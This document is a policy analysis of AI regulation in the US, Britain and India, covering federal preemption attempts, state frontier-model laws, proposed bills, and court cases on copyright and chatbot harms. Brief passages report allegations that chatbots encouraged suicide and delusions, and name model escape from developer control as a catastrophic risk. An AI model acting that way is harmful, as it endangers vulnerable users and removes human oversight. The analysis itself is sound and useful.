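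In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It made exceptions for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The bill set no federal AI standard to replace the state laws.

Republican leaders had put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes. But budget bills may contain only measures that are mainly about money. Senators therefore rewrote the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for protecting artists' voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions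 were too weak, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that critics of the ban had argued consumers would suffer disproportionately. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because many Republicans who had been willing to accept the ban joined the majority once it was certain to fail. Still, the leadership could not find 50 votes for it even in a Senate its own party controlled. That autumn, congressional leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, but they left it out in December.

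### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, days after that second failure, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave three reasons for acting against state laws: different rules in 50 states are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws unlawfully regulate business beyond the state's borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it did, his administration would act against the state laws it considered most onerous.

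Because Trump could not override state laws himself, he ordered officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list would lose part of their money from a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
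- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state either passing no conflicting AI law or signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.

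Each method has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California pork law that affected how farmers in other states raised their pigs. Federal officials can attach conditions to grants only if Congress has allowed them to. The communications regulator's powers cover telephone, broadcasting and similar services, and a language model is not clearly any of these.

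The FTC theory is also questionable. Trump's example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models "to produce false results". The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. For example, a bank can stop using postcodes to score loan applicants without deceiving anyone.

In the order, Trump told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to that proposal. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from counting one against a state that applies for a grant.

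The Justice Department intervened on the side of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The threat of losing grants may have influenced states more than any lawsuit, because legislators can't know in advance which grants a new law would put at risk. But the threat did not stop New York, whose governor signed a law on frontier models later in December.

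### The March 2026 framework and a third attempt

In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, bar states from regulating AI development, and stop them from penalising developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. Congress would not create a new body to make AI rules, and existing regulators would handle uses of AI in their own fields.

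The White House proposal is close to the British arrangement for AI in general, but British ministers accepted that frontier developers would eventually need a law of their own. The proposal would have barred states from regulating how a company develops a frontier model, without creating a new federal regulator to do so.

In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought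 the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill did not directly cover most businesses that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

In July the two sponsors, with the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, introduced a narrower bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would have required risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and it still aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

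### Is a government that blocks other governments still abstaining?

The federal government has placed no binding, AI-specific safety duty on the companies that build frontier models. But a federal statute that stopped California from enforcing its AI laws would itself be a binding rule about AI, which courts would enforce against states instead of companies. When the federal government only abstains, states and others can still regulate. If the House's ten-year ban had become law, Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws without imposing federal safety duties in their place.

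There are good reasons for Congress, rather than the states, to set the rules for AI. Most leading developers have their headquarters in California and sell the same model nationwide, so a Californian law can determine what people in Ohio get, although Ohioans did not elect the legislators who passed it. Frontier models also affect defence and foreign policy, which are federal matters. But neither these reasons nor the complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports banning state laws without federal rules to replace them.

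Preemption also conflicts with the argument from uncertainty. If nobody yet knows which AI rules work, it helps to have a few states try different ones while the others watch. A ten-year ban would have prevented most of these experiments, and Congress would have learned little about regulating AI in that time.

The attempts at preemption differed in substance. The 2025 ban was deregulation, and its only real justification was the innovation argument. Executive Order 14365 put pressure on the states and promised light federal rules that did not yet exist. The June 2026 draft proposed replacing state regulation with federal regulation, and the dispute was over whether the federal part was strong enough.

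### What the states passed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and about a year later, in September 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53.

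SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model that helps with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack largely on its own, or escapes its developer's control.

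When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. For models it uses only internally, it must send risk summaries to the state. This matters because a developer can run a dangerous model for months before the public hears of it. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators promised amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

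| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
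| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These laws mainly make some voluntary commitments binding. Suppose a developer's published framework says that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test to launch before a rival. Before 2026 the company risked only bad publicity, but now California's attorney general can sue it. But the company writes the framework itself, and it can drop the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state can require a model to pass a test or block its release.

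The penalties are also small. For the smallest companies subject to the main duties, which have revenue of just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The fine alone would not deter a company that would gain tens of millions of dollars from an early launch, although the company might worry about the evidence that a lawsuit would make public.

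Illinois has binding laws on particular uses of AI. A law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. It applies even to very small firms and to models of any size. An August 2025 law bars anyone from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Both laws put the duty on whoever uses the AI or offers the service, so they could not replace a frontier AI law like California's.

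The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is much more convincing for laws like those in Illinois and Colorado than for frontier laws. A national employer may have to follow different procedures in each state where it hires. A frontier developer faces two statutes with the same main thresholds, and can meet most of the requirements of both by writing one framework and keeping to the shorter reporting deadline. The companies subject to these statutes' main duties are also among those best able to afford lawyers.

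### Voluntary testing in Washington

While the states passed their laws, the administration became more involved in testing frontier models. In May 2026 it prepared an executive order on testing and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change from his largely hands-off approach".

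Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. Developers can choose to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as banks or power grid operators. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

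Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), described the order as "voluntary in form" but also as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. A company that depends on federal contracts, export licences and goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The administration had already put pressure on one developer, Anthropic, which refused to remove protections that stopped the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) said the White House took a regulatory approach to Anthropic after the refusal, despite the president's commitment to deregulation.

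Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation). Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because outsiders who don't know what the government does when it is worried about a model can't tell whether the developer made any changes as a result.

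At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would keep a system of self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

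In one way the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require outside audits. But under the accord each company hires and pays its own auditor, and there is no penalty if the auditor is lenient or the company ignores the findings. Company accounts once had a similar weakness. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public body in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, but no such body exists for AI auditors.

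### Three bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. By early December members had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

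| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
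| What sets it apart | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Developer liability and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would require developers to submit to evaluation, but it would set no federal standard for how safe a model must be. This would let the regulator adapt as the technology changes, but a developer whose model was blocked could more easily challenge the decision by arguing that it had broken no rule.

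The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim thinks this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers already wait for the government's consent, and a statute would mainly add what the informal system lacks, such as published criteria and a legal duty on companies that would otherwise refuse to wait. Trump's order is evidence against Hashim's view, since it rules out using the voluntary framework to create a licensing requirement.

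The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, so the law would cover the period when a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim points out that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most duties would begin in December 2028, when the models in use would be several generations newer than those its drafters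 had in mind.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act aimed for uniform national standards. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, had asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. All three bills would provide that floor, but the FRONTIER Act would not set binding standards.

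The main obstacles to these bills are time and the president. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump could veto any that pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He has asked for a light national standard that displaces state laws, but none of these bills displaces the stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor.

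## Court rulings where no AI statute applied

The British and US governments left AI mostly to existing law, so judges have to decide what that law means for AI companies. A legislature can wait for better information, but once somebody sues, a court has to rule on whether a law about photographs or defective goods covers an image generator or a chatbot.

### How a lawsuit becomes a rule

People who believe an AI system has harmed them look for an older law that might cover the harm, such as copyright or product liability. The company usually answers that the law doesn't apply. In American courts, the judge first assumes the claimant's facts are true and asks whether the law could apply to them. If it could, the two sides must exchange relevant documents in a stage called discovery. The judge may then give summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on any point where the important facts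 are not in dispute. The rest goes to trial.

A trial judge's decision binds only the parties, although other judges may find it persuasive and other claimants will copy an argument that worked. An appeal court's decision binds the courts below it. The United States has twelve regional federal appeal courts, which can disagree with one another until the Supreme Court decides the question. If the parties settle, the case ends and no higher court reviews what the judge said.

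### Getty Images and the place of training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused the English company Stability AI of copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The case could have established whether a developer may train a model in Britain on copyrighted work without a licence. But Getty dropped that claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It also dropped a claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts that generated them. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court wrote that it was "no part of this court's task to consider issues that have been abandoned".

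Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on a British law that forbids a business to import an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was such an article, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge agreed that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable model could count (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the model was not a copy of Getty's pictures, because it had never stored them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced Getty's watermarks. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the case gave "very little clarity" on whether training is lawful.

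In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge allowed Getty in December 2025 to appeal on the copyright point, which no court had considered before. She also insisted that her order say that Getty had abandoned the other claims after fighting them "all the way to closing submissions", so that no one could later suggest she had ruled on them.

The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Its scope is limited, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) suggests. The judges can decide whether a model trained abroad becomes an infringing copy when somebody brings it into Britain, but not whether training in Britain would be lawful. Narayan, the AI minister, treated that second question as settled when he argued against a bill. Even a win for Getty might not affect most chatbots,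 since they run on servers abroad and nobody imports the model itself.

Courts in other countries may disagree with the English ones. A week after the *Getty* judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because users could get the lyrics out with simple prompts.

### American rulings on training data

US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect mattered most in the early AI rulings, according to Ohio State University Libraries. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

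| | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company copied | 2,243 editors' summaries of points of law, to train a legal search engine | Millions of books, many from pirate sites, to train language models and to keep a permanent library | Books from pirate sites, to train language models |
| Ruling on fair use | Not fair | Training was fair, but building a library from pirated books was not | Fair on the evidence in this case, though training usually would not be |
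| Stage reached | An appeal court upheld the ruling in September 2026 | Settled for $1.5 billion | In July 2026 nobody had appealed on fair use, and a trial on other issues lay ahead |

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) as the first AI training case that a US appeal court has decided. ROSS, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos whose writers had used Westlaw's summaries to frame the questions. The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It ruled that ROSS's use was not fair because the company had copied the summaries for a highly similar purpose and hoped to become a direct competitor.

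ROSS's software only retrieved passages from existing court opinions. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling very broadly, to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The judges' own summary is narrower and rests on direct competition. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large cases are in California and New York.

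Two judges on the same California federal court decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey* within two days of each other in June 2025, and they disagreed about the market harm from competing books. In *Bartz*, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. In *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because one model can help people produce an enormous number of competing books with very little effort. But the authors in *Kadrey* had offered almost no evidence of such harm, so Meta won. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering". Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only the thirteen authors who had sued.

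Anthropic settled *Bartz* because of the pirated library. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, and the case covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic risked paying between $360 million and $72 billion. It agreed to pay about $3,000 a book. According to LexisNexis, the total is the largest known copyright payout in US history. Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. It compensated authors for how Anthropic had obtained their books, and no appeal court will now review Alsup's view that the training itself was fair use.

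A UBC Wiki page for librarians cites a count of 80 US copyright suits against AI companies by February 2026, most of them still in discovery. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), judges are converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but they disagree sharply on other issues. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) identifies the critical question as whether the models help people create new work or substitute for the works they learned from. The *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI raises this question directly.

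### Chatbots as defective products

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, as well as the company's founders and Google. No statute set safety rules for companion chatbots, so she relied mainly on product liability, negligence and Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a dangerous design or a missing warning.

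The company argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as a component supplier.

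The Google decision matters to the argument that existing law is enough because product liability law can hold the supplier of a defective part responsible, at least where a judge accepts that software is a product. By contrast, in the British government's hypothetical hiring case, the law usually applied to the firm that used the model but seldom to the company that trained it.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on undisclosed terms. They did so before an appeal court had ruled on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its words are protected speech.

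Other families were already using the same approach against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in California that August, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press. Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in these cases, since a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a troubled person's life.

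State governments have an easier route. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

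A consumer protection suit concerns what the company told the public, so a state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can usually seek penalties and an order changing how the company behaves. These suits were less than two months old in early December. Courts would have to decide how safe a product used by hundreds of millions of people must be before a company can call it safe, when a small proportion of those people come to harm.

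### Orders against deepfakes in India

Indian judges have used personality rights, which protect a person's control over the commercial use of their identity, against AI imitations. In September 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor asked the Delhi High Court to stop websites and sellers from exploiting his name, face, voice and catchphrase. The court granted an interim order after hearing only his side. The order barred the defendants, including people Kapoor could not yet identify, from imitating him with AI. The judge based it largely on Kapoor's fame, because celebrities earn part of their living from endorsements.

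The singer Arijit Singh obtained an interim order from the Bombay High Court in July 2024. Some defendants offered tools that could turn any recording into an imitation of his voice. The judge held that merely providing such a tool without his permission violated his rights. This went further than Kapoor's order, because it made the tool's provider responsible as well as its user.

Other film stars, including Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband Abhishek Bachchan, later won similar orders in Delhi. Interim orders only protect the claimant until a full hearing, so they settle little about the law. It is also unclear how much they help people who aren't famous. A student whose classmates make a sexual deepfake of her, for example, has no endorsements to protect. She has claims under privacy and criminal law, but she may not be able to afford a High Court lawsuit.

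### Evidence and money

Courts are good at establishing facts. Discovery in *Bartz* showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, which it had not disclosed under any voluntary commitment. Getty's lawyers acknowledged that oral evidence at the twelve-day *Getty* hearing had influenced their decision to drop the training claims. Legislative committees rarely examine a company's engineers so closely. But companies can ask a judge to keep sensitive documents secret, and a settlement may keep the evidence from the public.

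Lawsuits can also cost companies much more than penalties under American state AI laws. Anthropic's settlement is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. Garcia and the *Bartz* plaintiffs got compensation, while a fine under SB 53 would go to the state.

Lawsuits can change products before any final judgment. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. Lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because federal regulators and California's legislators were also pressuring chatbot companies that autumn.

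Litigation is slow compared with AI development. By the time the High Court made its final order in *Getty*, Stability had retired every version of the model at issue. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and Brinsa recounts that ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and lost its appeal five years later. The cost of defending a case can matter more to a small company than the outcome, which weakens the claim that leaving AI to existing law protects start-ups.

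### Do judges learn better than early legislators?

Supporters of case-by-case law accept that it is slow but argue that it produces better rules. A judge decides one dispute on detailed evidence, and later judges can refine the rule or reject it. A legislature has to guess at problems in advance, and its mistakes are hard to undo. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made this argument about the internet in a 1996 essay, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, and warned that legislative error is most common "when the technology is galloping forward". The EU AI Act gives his argument some support, because the European Commission's original 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

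The copyright cases also support his view. In 2023 the trial judge in *ROSS*, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused to rule for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He later reconsidered that ruling and, according to the ABA Journal, changed his mind about what makes a summary original enough for copyright. In answering Alsup, Chhabria showed later claimants what evidence of market harm to collect. None of these judges needed a definition of AI. American judges began developing the fair use doctrine in 1841, and Congress did not write it into statute until 1976.

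But 135 years is a long time to refine a rule, and judges learn only from the disputes that reach them. Companies have some control over which ones do. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. AI developers are in this position. Anthropic settled *Bartz* after a ruling that its training was fair use, and the defendants in *Garcia* settled before an appeal court could rule on whether chatbots are products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, reports that Getty and Stability have agreed to try private dispute resolution after discovery, so their American case may also end out of public view.

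Courts therefore learn well where many people suffer similar harm, can afford to sue or find a lawyer to take the case, and refuse to settle. Copyright comes closest to meeting these conditions, because publishers have money and a long-term interest in the rule. Families of people harmed by chatbots usually lack both, and a bereaved parent has good reason to accept a settlement. The attorneys general could make up for this, since they can refuse to settle and seek a public judgment. Judges could also keep learning under a statute. One that required companies to report serious incidents would give courts evidence that claimants now need years of litigation to obtain.

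Easterbrook's argument is weakest for dangers that have not yet caused harm. A claimant in a US federal court must show an injury that has happened or is imminent, so nobody can sue just because a developer is about to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The prospect of paying damages might make the developer more careful, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has $100 billion and causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay only a tenth, and the victims have nobody else to collect the rest from.

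Consumer protection law can sometimes apply before anyone is hurt, since an attorney general may be able to sue a developer for deception if the developer skips safety tests it promised its customers.

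## India: from no separate AI law to preparing one

The Indian judges who issued orders against deepfakes had no AI statute to apply because the government had decided against one. The government kept to that decision, with some wavering, from April 2023 until the summer of 2026, when officials announced they would start drafting an AI law. By then it had placed binding duties on online platforms by amending rules under a statute from 2000.

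### A refusal in 2023 and an advisory in 2024

On 5 April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, told the lower house of Parliament in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. His ministry gave an economic reason, calling AI a strategic area that would have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, according to The Morung Express' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country*.

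CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth* quotes Vaishnaw acknowledging the risks of bias, privacy violations, opaque systems and doubt about who is responsible for harm. He favoured voluntary measures to address them, with government agencies working on standards for responsible AI and promoting good practice.

Around the same time, Vaishnaw's ministry published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In June 2023 the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the government would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm" (Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023)). That August, Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn. The two ministers' statements are compatible if Vaishnaw meant only that the state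 would not restrict the development of AI. But the Digital India Act never reached Parliament and had stalled by December 2025, according to Singh's *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025).

The government departed most sharply from its hands-off policy in an advisory on 1 March 2024. The ministry told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, and to label such a model's output as possibly wrong. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar had said that the answer broke Indian law. The advisory came weeks before a general election, and Vaishnaw defended it as "necessary for the safety of the democratic process" (Lokmat Times, 2024). He said it applied to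 models on social media platforms.

After strong industry criticism, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version no longer required permission but still required labels. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) report in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* that one official attributed the first version to another agency's influence, not to the ministry itself. Another official, who helped frame AI policy, complained to them that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

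IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. Platforms took this one seriously because section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 protects them from liability for what their users post, a protection called safe harbour, only if they exercise due diligence. The ministry presented the advisory as guidance on what due diligence required, so a platform that ignored it risked a court later deciding that it had forfeited that protection.

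For two weeks, a government whose policy was not to regulate AI asked for something stricter than the EU AI Act, which lets developers release general-purpose models without seeking permission. The advisory did not define "unreliable", set a deadline for officials to decide, or offer an appeal. Companies can plan for a statute much more easily than for an advisory like this. If the aim of having no AI law was to encourage investment, the advisory worked against it.

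### Why the government thought existing law was enough

In December 2024 Rajeev Shukla, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether the government was planning an AI law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw's answer, printed in *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) by the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), described the data protection act of 2023, the duties of platforms under the IT Rules, and an advisory group that was working on a regulatory framework for AI. It did not say whether a law was planned or give a reason for not having one. He may have thought existing law was sufficient for the time being, but he did not say so.

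There was little demand for a general AI law in India at that time. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. None of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, and most of the civil society representatives also opposed a comprehensive one for the time being. The group was a small, anonymous set of specialists, but their views suggest that the government was not simply giving in to companies. The group disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Academics thought it was ill-equipped for the new risks, and one scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies.

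The government published its full reasoning on 5 November 2025 in the India AI Governance Guidelines. It had asked the drafting committee to draw on existing laws and to review developments abroad, according to an explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The committee set out seven principles, which it called sutras:

- Trust is the foundation.
- People come first.
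- Innovation takes priority over restraint.
- AI should be fair and should not exclude anyone.
- Somebody should be accountable for it.
- Users and regulators should be able to understand it.
- It should be safe, resilient and sustainable.

Under the third of these, the committee preferred responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. Its recommendations covered infrastructure, skills and training, policy and regulation, reducing risks, accountability, and institutions. The committee recommended a database of AI incidents and a new group to coordinate policy between ministries, but no new legal duties for companies.

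The committee thought existing law could deal with many of the risks. If someone uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, for example, the IT Act and the criminal code already apply. If a developer trains a model on personal data without consent, the data protection act applies. Officials were to fill any gaps they found with targeted amendments.

On 16 December S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the government would not make new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", to avoid hindering innovation (The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025)). "Try to see what we can do with existing law," he added (Outlook Money's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*). Krishnan described this preference for existing law as his general inclination in a country that already had many laws.

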